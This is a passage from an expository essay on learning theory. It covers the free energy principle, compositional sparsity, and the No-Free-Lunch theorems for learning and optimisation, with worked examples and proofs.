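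Here s runs over the possible hidden causes, p(o, s) is the model's probability for the cause and the observation together, and q(s) is the creature's current belief about the cause. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the belief that Bayes' rule would give. D is never negative, so the free energy is never less than the surprise.

Suppose a mouse hears a rustle. Its model assigns a probability of 1/4 to a cat and 3/4 to the wind. A cat would cause a rustle half the time and the wind one time in six, so each explanation contributes 1/8, and the probability of a rustle is 1/4. The surprise is therefore 2 bits. If the mouse keeps its original belief, the free energy is about 2.19 bits. If it raises the probability of a cat to 1/2, as Bayes' rule requires, the free energy falls to 2 bits, which equals the surprise.

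A change of belief can't bring the free energy below the surprise, but an action can lower the surprise itself by changing what the creature observes next. Friston and his colleagues call this combination of belief and action *active inference*. An agent chooses actions by comparing the free energy it expects under each plan. Mylonas (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, describes prior preferences as a key component of this method because they encode which future outcomes are desirable. For example, a modeller who wants a simulated animal to stay warm gives it a model in which it strongly expects to be warm.

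The best-known objection is the dark-room problem. If animals only want to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston and others reply that an animal's model includes food, light and movement, so an endless dark room would be very surprising to it. The reply works, but it means the same equation can predict either staying or leaving, depending on the model. The surprise of a dark room is about 0.15 bits if the model gives darkness a probability of 0.9, and about 3.3 bits if it gives darkness a probability of 0.1.

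Critics conclude that the free energy principle predicts nothing without a model of the organism, since a modeller can find expectations that make almost any behaviour unsurprising. Friston largely accepts this, and has compared the principle to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in mechanics, which experiments cannot refute in isolation. Hamilton's principle describes a pendulum only after a physicist writes down the pendulum's energies. On this view, the free energy principle is a method for building models of particular brains, and scientists test those models rather than the principle.

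That seems a fair defence of the principle as a tool, but it weakens much of the comparison with Maxwell's equations. Those equations also need boundary conditions, but they rule some things out in every circuit. A magnetic field line with a loose end, for example, would refute them. The free energy principle has no equally clear example of something it rules out. A physicist can also measure a pendulum's mass and length before watching it swing, whereas nobody can measure an animal's expectations from its brain in the same way. If a modeller infers them from the behaviour they are meant to explain, the fit is weak evidence for the principle.

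### Sparse compositionality and genericity

The position paper *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) gives an exact definition of *sparse compositionality*, Poggio and Gabrieli's first proposed law. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it can be built from smaller functions that each depend on only a few inputs, and if the number of smaller functions grows no faster than some power of d. For example, a table listing the last digit of the product of every combination of eight digits would have 100 million entries. Multiplying the digits in pairs and keeping only the last digit each time gives the same answer with a single table of 100 entries, used seven times.

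This law rests on a theorem: every function that a computer can work out efficiently is compositionally sparse. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, a paper that lists OpenAI's model GPT-5 as co-author, proves it as follows:

1. An efficient program finishes within a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each step depends on only a few stored symbols.
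2. Lay the steps out one after another as a circuit. Every gate in it has at most three inputs, and the number of gates is manageable.
3. Replace each gate with a tiny neural network. The result is a deep network, also of manageable size, that computes the function to any chosen precision.

The theorem does narrow the set of possible functions, because nearly all functions of 100 on/off switches would need more than 10²⁷ gates. But applying it to the world requires assuming that the functions people care about are efficiently computable, or close to functions that are. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) questions whether it is realistic to assume that unknown real-world relationships are compositionally sparse. It also quotes an earlier conjecture by Poggio and his colleagues that compositionality comes from the wiring of the human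 cortex and shows up in language. If so, some of the structure would lie in how people describe the world.

A more serious gap is that the theorem proves a network exists without showing how to find it. A modern cipher with a fixed secret key is efficiently computable, so the theorem guarantees that a reasonably small network can encrypt messages exactly as the cipher does. Yet cryptographers design ciphers so that nobody can learn this function from examples. The theorem alone therefore can't explain why training succeeds. Poggio acknowledges part of the difficulty in the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Compositional sparsity and learnability*, where he says that it is hard to select a "good" decomposition. In *A Perspective* (2026), however, he says that sparse compositionality also explains why optimisation remains tractable.

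Poggio and Gabrieli propose the other law, genericity, to fill this gap. They call a function generic if it keeps the same general character when the zero points of its inputs shift. They expect such functions to have substantial linear terms, meaning that each input has some effect of its own. Gradient descent can then use these separate effects to improve its estimate before it has learned how the inputs combine.

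Parity is an example of a function without this property. Suppose a lamp lights when an odd number of 30 switches are on. A chain of 29 two-input steps computes this, so parity is compositionally sparse. But if the switches are set at random, even someone who knows 29 of them cannot tell whether the lamp is on, so gradient descent gets almost no signal. If the lamp instead lights when most of the switches are on, each switch gives a little information about whether it is lit.

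Zero points matter because shifting them can add linear terms to a formula. The product xy has none, but moving both zero points by one gives (x+1)(y+1) = xy + x + y + 1, which has two. A product lacks linear terms only if the zero points are in exactly the right place. That makes genericity plausible for quantities such as temperature, where the zero on a thermometer is a convention. It is less convincing for on/off switches, which have no scale to shift.

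Poggio and Gabrieli treat genericity as a working assumption. A draft book from the Poggio Lab calls both principles "logical inevitabilities", but it derives genericity by assuming an invariance. Even if the derivation is sound, it doesn't show that the world has that invariance.

### What each proposal needs from outside

The entropic force defines a goal, but the programmer has to supply the model of the world. The free energy principle adds a rule for revising beliefs, though its goals are part of the model the modeller supplies. Poggio and Gabrieli describe conditions under which a short learning procedure could succeed, and whether those conditions hold depends on the world. In each case, most of the content of a short, general principle comes from a separate model or assumption. For a learner, this includes its inductive bias.

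## The No-Free-Lunch theorem for learning

A learner with no inductive bias can do no better than guess about cases it has not seen. The No-Free-Lunch theorem for learning makes this precise, though the worry behind it is much older than computers.

### From Hume to Wolpert

In 1739 the philosopher David Hume argued that seeing two things occur together, however often, gives people no reason to draw conclusions about cases they haven't observed. Pointing out that nature has been regular so far doesn't answer him, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the step he questioned. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* credits Mitchell (1980), Schaffer (1994) and Wolpert (1996) with showing, more and more rigorously, that learning without a bias is futile.

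David Wolpert had an early version of the No-Free-Lunch theorem by 1992. Cullen Schaffer built on it and called his result a "conservation law for generalization performance", because a learner that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares any two learners, A and B, by their errors on unseen cases. It shows that there are "as many" target functions (the true rules a learner is trying to find) favouring A as favouring B. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (Schurz, 2016) calls the theorem a radicalised version of Hume's scepticism.

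Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the idea with breakfast. Every morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This is because the history can be worked out from the method and the days on which it was right, so each of the eight patterns of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history.

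### The counting proof

Ebtekar and colleagues give a version of the theorem for functions with finitely many inputs and answers. Suppose there are n inputs, each with k possible answers, and the learner has seen the correct answers for m of the inputs.

1. A function is a list of n answers. The data settle m of them and leave n − m open, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data.
2. Pick any unseen input and any answer to it. That settles one more entry in the list, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions give this answer.
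3. The number is the same for every answer. Whatever the learner guesses, exactly one in k of the fitting functions agrees with it.

A random guess is also right one time in k. Since the tie holds for every training set, it holds on average over all of them.

In their example, the inputs and answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around after 18, as the hours on a clock do after 12. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations. They divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0, with about 15 quintillion functions giving each answer.

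As with the three pairs of numbers earlier, a cubic fits just as well as the obvious guess, f(x) = x. The cubic here is x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11). At 0, the obvious guess gives 0, while the cubic gives −352, which wraps around to 9.

A statistician might object that cubics are too flexible. There are only 361 straight lines here but 130,321 functions of the form ax³ + bx² + cx + d, so it is no surprise that one of these fits three points. Learning theory partly supports this objection: if a learner chooses from a small class of functions, its results on the training data are probably a good guide to its results on new data. But the cubic also belongs to a class of only 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + cx + d. The lines do well and this other class does badly if the true function is f(x) = x, and the reverse holds if it is the cubic.

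Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built the second class after seeing the three observations, which feels like cheating. They conclude that the two classes are formally symmetric without a prior preference for lines, even though only the second feels tailored to the data. A general preference for low-degree formulas isn't a safe rule either, because it would do badly on the function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which is just as easy to describe.

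### The exact conditions

The theorem only counts errors on inputs outside the training data. A learner that remembers its three observations gets those three right and, averaged over all functions, gets about 0.84 correct answers on the other 16 inputs. A learner that ignores the data and guesses gets about one right out of all 19. The first learner does better over the whole domain, but only because it remembers the data. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, excludes the seen inputs to separate memory from generalisation, and says that this is neither the right nor the wrong way to measure performance.

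Wolpert also assumes that the answers in the training data do not depend on the function's values elsewhere, so the data give no clue to the unseen answers. If a teacher who knew the whole function chose helpful examples, her choice would carry information about those answers, and some learning algorithms could then do better on average than others.

The loss, the penalty for a wrong guess, must be *homogeneous*. This means that a guess's penalties, added up over every possible true answer, come to the same total whatever the guess. Counting mistakes meets this condition, since every guess is wrong for 18 of the 19 answers. With squared error, the total depends on the guess. If all answers from 0 to 18 are equally likely, always guessing 9 gives an average squared error of 30, while always guessing 0 gives 111. A learner can therefore do better by guessing near the middle, without learning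 anything from the data.

Finally, all target functions must have equal weight. This is the most disputed condition. It makes a function's outputs like independent rolls of a fair die, one for each input, so seeing some of them reveals nothing about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard equal weighting as an unmotivated assumption that amounts to assuming learning is impossible.

Wolpert replies that he does not believe the world is like this and uses the equal weights as a mathematical tool. He also proves a version that averages over all possible priors. If learner A beats learner B under some priors, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest. But this average weights all priors equally, which by symmetry again gives every function equal weight, so the disputed assumption remains, now applied to priors instead of functions. Wolpert argues more convincingly that it isn't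 enough to point out that the real world is not uniform. A non-uniform world could favour the cubic as easily as the line, so anyone who recommends a learner has to say how the world departs from uniformity.

"As many" refers to wins weighted by their size. Suppose one learner always answers 0 for an unseen input and another picks one of the 19 answers at random. The random learner does slightly better on 18 out of every 19 functions, because it has a 1 in 19 chance of being right and the other has none. On the remaining functions, the learner that answers 0 is always right, which makes the averages equal.

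Cross-validation is a standard technique in which a scientist hides part of the data, tests several methods on the hidden part and uses the one that did best. *Anti-cross-validation* uses the one that did worst. Under the theorem's conditions, even these two have the same average error, because anti-cross-validation can do better in some cases. Suppose the true answer is 1 for the first five of ten inputs and 0 for the other five, and the scientist has seen only the first five. One method predicts the more common answer so far, and another predicts the less common one. Cross-validation chooses the first method and gets every unseen input wrong, while anti-cross-validation chooses the second and gets them all right.

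Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, concedes that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation. He concludes that scientists share a prior that favours testing on hidden data, and that this prior, unlike most, is undisputed, even though nobody has managed to write it down.

### Why log loss breaks the tie

Learners still tie when they give probabilities instead of single guesses, if the penalty on a yes-or-no question is one minus the probability given to the true answer. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that a cautious forecaster does very well or very badly on fewer histories than a bold one, but has the same average penalty of 1/2.

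Under log loss, the unique best forecast gives each of k equally likely answers a probability of 1/k. A forecast's average loss over the k answers is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives them. Since these probabilities add up to one, their geometric mean can't exceed 1/k, and it equals 1/k only when they are all the same.

In the 19-value example, the even forecast loses about 4.25 bits on each unseen input. A forecaster who gives half the probability to the answer 0 and divides the rest equally loses about 4.95 bits on average, and one who is certain of any answer has an infinite average loss. So learners are not all equal under log loss, but the best one gives the even forecast on every unseen input, whatever training data it has seen.

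This applies to Solomonoff induction, whose guarantees are in log loss. On average over all sequences of a million bits, it does slightly worse than a predictor that always gives even odds. By its regret bound, it is never worse on any sequence by more than about the length of a short program, and on a million zeros it is better by nearly a million bits. Such large gains don't outweigh the small losses on average because sequences with a pattern are so rare.

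Schurz relies on guarantees of this type for *meta-induction*, which follows whichever methods have predicted best so far. He argues that it answers Hume's problem of induction, because in the long run it does almost as well as the best method available to it, whatever the world is like. Wolpert accepts that such guarantees need no assumption about probabilities. But he argues that under the usual form of Bayesian decision theory they give no reason to prefer one method to another, because all methods still have the same average error. He also accuses Schurz of favouring a particular prior, which Schurz denies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023). Even if Schurz is right, meta-induction, like any mixture of predictors, is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best method on its list.

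### The worst-case version

Many textbooks use the name "No Free Lunch" for a different theorem, whose conclusion doesn't average over problems. The best-known form comes from *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a proof of it that a computer can check.

The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and a training sample smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For every learner there is a problem that some predictor solves without a mistake, but on which the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7. The proof again uses counting:

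1. Let the sample contain m examples. Choose 2m of the inputs, make them equally likely, and consider every way of labelling them "yes" or "no".
2. The sample leaves at least m of these inputs unseen. Take one of them, and pair up the labellings that differ only there. The learner receives the same data under both members of a pair, so it gives the same answer and is wrong under exactly one of them.
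3. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong half the time on unseen inputs. These make up at least half of the 2m, so its average error over all 2m is at least 1/4.
4. At least one labelling must be as bad as the average. On that one, let p be the probability of drawing a sample after which the error exceeds 1/8. The expected error is at most p + (1−p)/8. It is also at least 1/4, so p is at least 1/7.

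The constants have no special meaning. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), for example, uses 1/10 for both the error and the probability. The condition on the sample is easy to meet, since a picture with just 100 black or white pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible forms.

| | Averaged version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | All learners have the same average error | Every learner has at least one problem on which it may well do badly |
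| Errors that count | Only those on unseen inputs | Those on all inputs |
| Weights on problems | Equal | None |
| Size of sample | Any that leaves some inputs unseen | Less than half of the possible inputs |

The worst-case version is compatible with one learner being much better than another on almost every problem anyone will meet. It gives no reason to think that anti-cross-validation is as good as cross-validation. It also doesn't show how common the bad problems are, and a different learner could solve each of them by favouring the right labelling from the start.

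The proof makes the 2m inputs equally likely, but inputs in real data seldom are. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, adapt the theorem to uneven data. They find that the amount of data needed grows with the exponential of the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. This exponential equals the number of inputs if all are equally likely, and is smaller if a few inputs occur most of the time.

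### Learning to learn

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the No-Free-Lunch theorem also applies to learning a bias from experience. For example, people may prefer simple rules because simple rules have worked before.

Suppose a learner has met a series of problems and even knows the complete target function of each. If we number the kⁿ possible functions, the series is itself a function from a problem's position to the number of its target function. The counting proof therefore applies to the series, so each possible next function appears in equally many of the continuations that fit the series so far. In the 19-value example, even if the target was f(x) = x in all of the first thousand problems, the next target could be any of about 2 × 10²⁴ functions, with equally many continuations for each.

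Wolpert gives a version with two professors, Smith and Jones, who design methods for solving problems. Smith's methods have usually done better. One rule predicts that Smith's will keep doing better, and another predicts that Jones's will now do better. The two rules are equally good when averaged over all possible worlds, even if Jones's method is to search at random.

The theorem also applies to evolution, even though evolution began with molecules that had no knowledge and produced animals that learn. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the 19 values. Every day, the creatures face one input, and only those that answer with f(x) = x survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, the survivors all answer those three inputs correctly. If the original population contained every function in equal numbers, only one survivor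 in 19, or about 5%, will pass a test on a new input, which is no better than chance.

A slight bias at the start changes this. Suppose that one creature in a thousand begins with f(x) = x and the rest have every function in equal numbers. Three days of selection leave only one in 6,859 of the rest alive, so about 87% of the survivors have f(x) = x, and about 88% of all survivors will pass the fourth test. Experience can greatly strengthen a small bias, but it can't create one in an unbiased population.

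Ebtekar and colleagues think life began with a bias toward functions that simple circuits can compute, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines. If so, the bias came from physics and chemistry, and evolution strengthened it.

### What a formula for intelligence must include

Any formula for learning must contain an inductive bias or get one from outside. Solomonoff induction contains one, because it gives more weight to shorter programs on its reference machine. Gradient descent gets much of its bias from outside, through the design of the network.

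Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods are like gradient descent in this respect. They distinguish *data-only* learners, which turn data directly into conclusions, from *model-dependent* ones, which also take a model, such as a class of functions to choose from. The theorem applies to data-only learners, and a model-dependent method becomes one once its model is chosen. But a method can still be better or worse relative to its model. Given the class of straight lines, for example, there are good reasons to pick the line that makes the fewest mistakes on the data rather than the one that makes the most, though these reasons don't show that straight lines were a good choice.

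Wolpert's formula measures how well a learner's bias suits the world. For every pair of functions, it multiplies the probability that the learner will choose the first by the probability that the second is true, given the data, and by the penalty for choosing the first when the second is true. The sum of these products is the learner's expected loss. The learner's probability of choosing a function describes only the learner, and the probability that a function is true describes only the world, so nobody can predict how well a learner will do from the learner alone.

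Defining the goal also requires a bias. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence weights each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. If it instead weighted every finite prediction problem equally and counted correct guesses, all agents would receive the same score.

The theorem sets no minimum length for the bias. Once someone has chosen a reference machine, the one-line rule "halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length" is a complete bias.

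## The No-Free-Lunch theorem for optimisation

A learner has to guess a function's value at a point it has not seen, whereas a search method can check the value. It can check only a limited number of points, so it needs a way to choose them. For example, an engineer who wants a wing with little drag has to choose which shapes to test if each one takes a day in a wind tunnel. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that every way of choosing the next point to test does equally well when averaged over all possible functions.

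### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes a finite set of points, X, and a finite set of values, Y. For the engineer, the points are wing shapes and the values are drag readings. A function gives every point a value, so there are |Y|^|X| possible functions, where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the two sets. Wolpert and Macready note that both sets are always finite in searches on digital computers, because computers store numbers in a limited number of bits.

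A search method is a rule that picks the next point, given the points tried so far and their values. It never picks the same point twice. It is also a *black-box* method, which means it gets information about the function only by evaluating it at one point after another. Hill climbing, for example, tries the points near the current one, moves to the highest and repeats. A method's score after m steps, such as the lowest drag found so far, can depend in any way on the m values it has found, but on nothing else.

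Under these conditions, every method observes any given sequence of m values on exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions. Since scores depend only on this sequence, all methods have the same average score under every scoring rule. For example, hill climbing and hill descending are equally good, on average, at finding a maximum.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps:

1. A method has no data at the start, so it always begins at the same point. The value there is y₁ for exactly one in |Y| of the functions.
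2. Suppose the claim holds for m steps, and take the functions on which the method has met the values y₁, …, yₘ. It has tried the same m points on all of them, because each choice depended only on earlier results. These functions therefore agree on the m points, and they include every possible way of filling in the rest.
3. The method now picks the same next point on all of them, and they divide equally among the |Y| values there. Each longer sequence therefore occurs on |Y|^(|X|−m−1) functions, as claimed.

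A method that flips coins amounts to a random choice among fixed rules, so it has the same average too.

### Eight functions

The smallest useful case has three points, a, b and c, and two values, 0 and 1, so there are eight possible functions. A fixed search tries a, then b, then c. A branching search also starts at a, then goes to c if the value at a is 0 and to b if it is 1.

| Values at a, b, c | Sequence met by the fixed search | Sequence met by the branching search |
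|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 010 |
| 010 | 010 | 001 |
| 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 |

Each of the eight sequences appears exactly once in each of the last two columns. The searches get different results only on 001 and 010, where their results are swapped. To find a 1, the fixed search needs three steps on 001 and two on 010, while the branching search needs two on 001 and three on 010. Each search finds a 1 within two steps on six of the eight functions.

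Methods that tie can all do badly. According to Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, if n of the |X| points are good enough and could be anywhere, any method needs (|X|+1)/(n+1) steps on average to find one. That is two steps when one point in three is good enough, and about 500,000 when only one in a million is.

Strauss and Balasubramanian argue in *No Free Lunch*, a commentary for the Santa Fe Institute, that anyone who shows that a new method beats the others on a set of test problems has also proved that it does worse on average over all other problems. This is correct if all the other problems count equally. But nearly all of them involve patternless functions, for the same reason that nearly all long strings of bits have no short program that generates them, and few researchers need to do well on such functions.

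### Which sets of functions produce a tie

People who use search methods care about some functions and not others. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that search methods still tie on a smaller set of functions exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function that is also in the set. The three functions with a single 1 (001, 010 and 100) form such a set. The pair 010 and 100 does not, because shuffling either one can give 001.

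They proved that all methods perform equally on a set of equally likely functions, under every scoring rule, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Wolpert and Macready had already noted in 1997 that methods still perform equally when the average covers only the rearrangements of one list of values. The new result was that on any set that isn't closed, some methods do better than others under at least one scoring rule. For instance, the pair 010 and 100, read as values at points a, b and c, isn't closed because it lacks 001. Searching this pair in the order a, b, c finds the 1 after 1.5 steps on average, while the order c, b, a takes 2.5.

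Igel and Toussaint's proof shows why, if a set is not closed, some methods must score differently on it under some scoring rule. Suppose the set contains a function f but not g, which is f with its values shuffled. One method tries the points in a fixed order. Another tries them in an order chosen so that it would find the same values on g, in the same sequence, as the first finds on f. The scoring rule gives one point for that complete sequence and nothing for any other. The first method scores on f, but the second could only score on g, which is not in the set. This scoring rule is artificial, though, so the proof doesn't guarantee a difference under a rule that anyone would want to use.

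Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the closed sets. Shuffling can turn a function with two 1s into any other function with two 1s, so a closed set that contains one of them must contain them all. Shuffling never changes the number of 1s, so the eight functions fall into four groups, with zero, one, two or three 1s, and a closed set is any combination of whole groups. Of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of functions, 2⁴ − 1 = 15 are closed.

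The share of sets that are closed falls extremely fast as the number of points grows. With two values and four points, 31 of 65,535 sets are closed. With two values and eight points, 511 of about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ are closed, or roughly 4 in 10⁷⁵. For any finite X and Y, the number of closed sets is 2^C − 1, where C is the number of ways to divide |X| points among |Y| values, counting only how many points each value gets.

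This count assumes that all sets of functions are equally likely, just as the theorem makes the disputed assumption that all functions are. Igel and Toussaint recognise that the few closed sets could still be the ones that matter in practice. They think this unlikely, because real problems usually limit how sharply values can change between neighbouring points. Some shuffle of the values would put the highest next to the lowest and break the limit, so the set would not be closed.

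Search methods may also come very close to a tie on a set that is not closed. There are 2¹⁰⁰ functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of 100 points. Removing one makes the set no longer closed, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the average scores of any two methods can differ by at most about 10⁻³⁰. Igel and Toussaint say that breaking the condition allows only a "Free Appetizer". *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) reports that some groups of search algorithms are more efficient than others on certain subsets of binary functions, and presents this as a challenge to the theorem's universality. But the 2001 result already predicts such differences for sets that are not closed.

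### Unequal weights

The tie can hold even when some functions are more likely than others. Igel and Toussaint proved that all methods tie under every scoring rule if and only if any two functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability. In the eight-function example, suppose 000 has a probability of 40%, each function with a single 1 has 10%, each with two 1s has 5%, and 111 has 15%. The searcher then knows that 1s are fairly rare but not where they are, so every method still does equally well.

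A probability distribution chosen at random has no chance of meeting this condition exactly. Again, this gives little information about how large the differences will be. Streeter showed that algorithms also do not tie when functions with shorter descriptions are more probable, as they are in Solomonoff induction.

Wolpert and Macready give a formula for what decides between two methods when there is no tie. The probability that a method gets a certain result is

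P(result) = Σ{f} P(f) · s(f)

where P(f) is the probability of the function f, and s(f) is 1 if the method gets the result on f and 0 if it does not. For the result "a 1 within two steps", s is 0 for the fixed search on 000 and 001, and for the branching search on 000 and 010. Everything else cancels, so the fixed search is better if 010 is more likely than 001, and worse if it is less likely.

As with learners, someone choosing between the two searches has to know which of the two functions is more likely, not just that their probabilities differ.

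### Lopsided contests with equal averages

Two methods with equal averages can still differ in how they win. Wolpert and Macready give an example with three points, a, b and c, three values, 1, 2 and 3, and two steps:

- Search S starts at a. It goes to b if the value there is 1 or 2, and to c if it is 3.
- Search T starts at b. It goes to a if the value there is 1, and otherwise to c.

If the values at a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3, S finds 1 and 2, while T finds 2 and 3. There is no function on which S finds 2 and 3 while T finds 1 and 2. Suppose a search scores two points for finding 2 and 3, none for finding 1 and 2, and one for anything else. T then beats S by two points on one function, and S never beats T by two. Their average scores are still equal, because S wins by one point on two more functions than T does.

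In 1997 Wolpert and Macready did not know how common differences of this kind were or how large they could be. In 2020 Wolpert speculated that such differences might eventually justify preferring cross-validation to anti-cross-validation, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Repeated points, running time and open boxes

Many real search programs keep no record of the points they have tried, so they try some again. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct points. If repeats count, searches no longer tie, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) traces this to a failure of closure under permutation. In the eight-function example, a search that tries a twice finds a 1 within two steps on only four functions, whereas any search that tries two different points does so on six. Avoiding repeats is therefore good advice whatever the function, as long as the function never changes and testing is exact.

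When results are noisy, repeating a trial can be useful. A gambler with ten slot machines and a thousand plays has to return to the same machines to learn which pays best. Wolpert and Macready note in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) that, for this reason, the theorem need not apply to such problems.

The theorem also doesn't count the time a method takes to choose its next point. Two methods might find equally good wings in 100 tests, even if one takes a millisecond to pick each shape and the other takes an hour. The second method can be slower on all other functions too, which would make it worse overall.

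Other methods fall outside the theorem because they get some of their facts about the problem from its formula instead of from tests, so they are not black-box methods. A program that seeks the shortest delivery route can add up the first five legs, find that they are already longer than the best complete route so far, and discard every route that begins with them. This technique, *branch and bound*, rules out millions of routes without testing them. Gradient descent is another example, since it uses the slope of the error as well as its value.

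### Free lunches in self-play

Wolpert and Macready found a more surprising exception in self-play, where a program trains by playing games against itself. After a limited number of training games, the designer picks a champion strategy. The champion's score is its payoff against an outside opponent's most damaging reply.

Their smallest example has two strategies for the champion, two replies for the opponent, and payoffs of ½ or 1. The four pairings allow 16 possible games, each a table of payoffs. The designer can try two pairings before choosing the champion. A thorough designer tries the first strategy against both replies, while a broad designer tries both strategies against the first reply. Each then picks the strategy with the best expected score, given the results.

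| Training | Average score over the 16 games |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625 |
| Broad: both strategies, one reply | 0.688 |
| Thorough: one strategy, both replies | 0.719 |

A strategy scores 1 only if both its payoffs are 1, which happens one time in four, so the average without training is 0.625. The thorough designer keeps the first strategy if it is safe and otherwise switches to the second, which still has a one in four chance of being safe. Her average is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.625, or about 0.719. The broad designer sees at least one payoff of 1 in three games out of four, but the untested reply to that strategy is bad half the time.

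The designers do not tie because the score depends both on the values found in training and on replies that a designer may never have tested. All 16 games have equal weight, but the worst-case payoffs are uneven, since both strategies have a worst case of ½ in nine of the games. The thorough designer makes better use of this unevenness, even though she knows nothing about the particular game.

As the numbers of strategies and replies grow, with as many training games as strategies, the average for thorough training approaches 1 + 1/e (about 1.37) times the average without training, while broad training ends up only slightly better than no training. In the 16-game example, thorough training never does worse than broad training, which fits Wolpert and Macready's description of the better method as superior for all possible payoff functions. But in their simulations of larger games, thorough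 training did at least as well as broad training in fewer than three games out of four, so in general it is better only on average.

They add that the original theorem still holds for biological species that evolve together, provided the populations never return to an earlier state. In evolution there is no champion to select for a later contest, so a score need not depend on anything beyond what has already happened.

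### The dispute over infinite domains

The original proof requires finite sets, but an engineer might treat a wing's thickness as any number between two limits. Auger and Teytaud argued in *Continuous lunches are free!* (2007) that the theorem fails for such continuous domains. For domains that are infinite but countable, such as the whole numbers, they found that the natural extension of the theorem fails but a weaker form holds.

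Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009), in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, replied that the failure came from the use of probability. They proved a version for sets of any size that compares collections of results without averaging them. If a score depends on only a finite number of steps, all methods tie on any infinite set of functions that is closed under permutation. For scores that depend on the whole search, the theorem covers only methods that reach every point without having to finish one infinite run of steps before starting another. This excludes, for example, a search of the whole numbers that tries every odd number before trying 2.

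*Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (Vose, 2015) explains why the two results are compatible. Auger and Teytaud considered only *measurable* functions. Roughly, a function is measurable if the fraction of its domain with values below any given level is well defined. A function that is 1 on the left half of an interval and 0 on the right half is measurable, but a shuffle can scatter the 1s over a set so irregular that it has no definite length. The shuffled function is then not measurable. Vose proves that a set of measurable functions on an interval can be closed under permutation only if each function has a single value almost everywhere. The theorem therefore applies to no interesting set of such functions.

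In *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (2014), Alabert, Caballero and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another route. They found a gap in Auger and Teytaud's proof but agreed with the result. They also gave an example of a tie on a continuous domain, in which every point gets an independent random value. If the values come from a bell curve, however, such a function almost certainly has no minimum to search for. Once they required measurability and a finite variance, the only random functions that still produced a tie were essentially constant.

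Vose calls measurability an "artificial constraint", but it seems natural for a quantity like drag, because without it an engineer could not define the average drag over a range of thicknesses. It gives her little practical help, though, because her computer divides the range into a finite number of steps. Every function on a finite set is measurable, so the 1997 theorem applies again.

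## How structure in the world restores differences between methods

The No-Free-Lunch theorems give every possible function equal weight. The usual reply is that real problems have patterns, which make some functions more likely than others, so a method biased toward patterns should do better on these problems than one that isn't. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a single bias of this kind, toward data with a short description, suits many fields. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a different reply, which makes no general claim about the world.

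### How rare patterns are

Nearly all long strings have no pattern that a program could use to shorten them, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. If the programs are self-delimiting, at most one string in 2ᵏ of a given length can be compressed by k bits or more.

Even a small saving on a long string is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance. If a program prints a list of a million yes-or-no answers and is 1% shorter than the list, it saves 10,000 bits. Fewer than one list in 10³⁰¹⁰ can be shortened that much.

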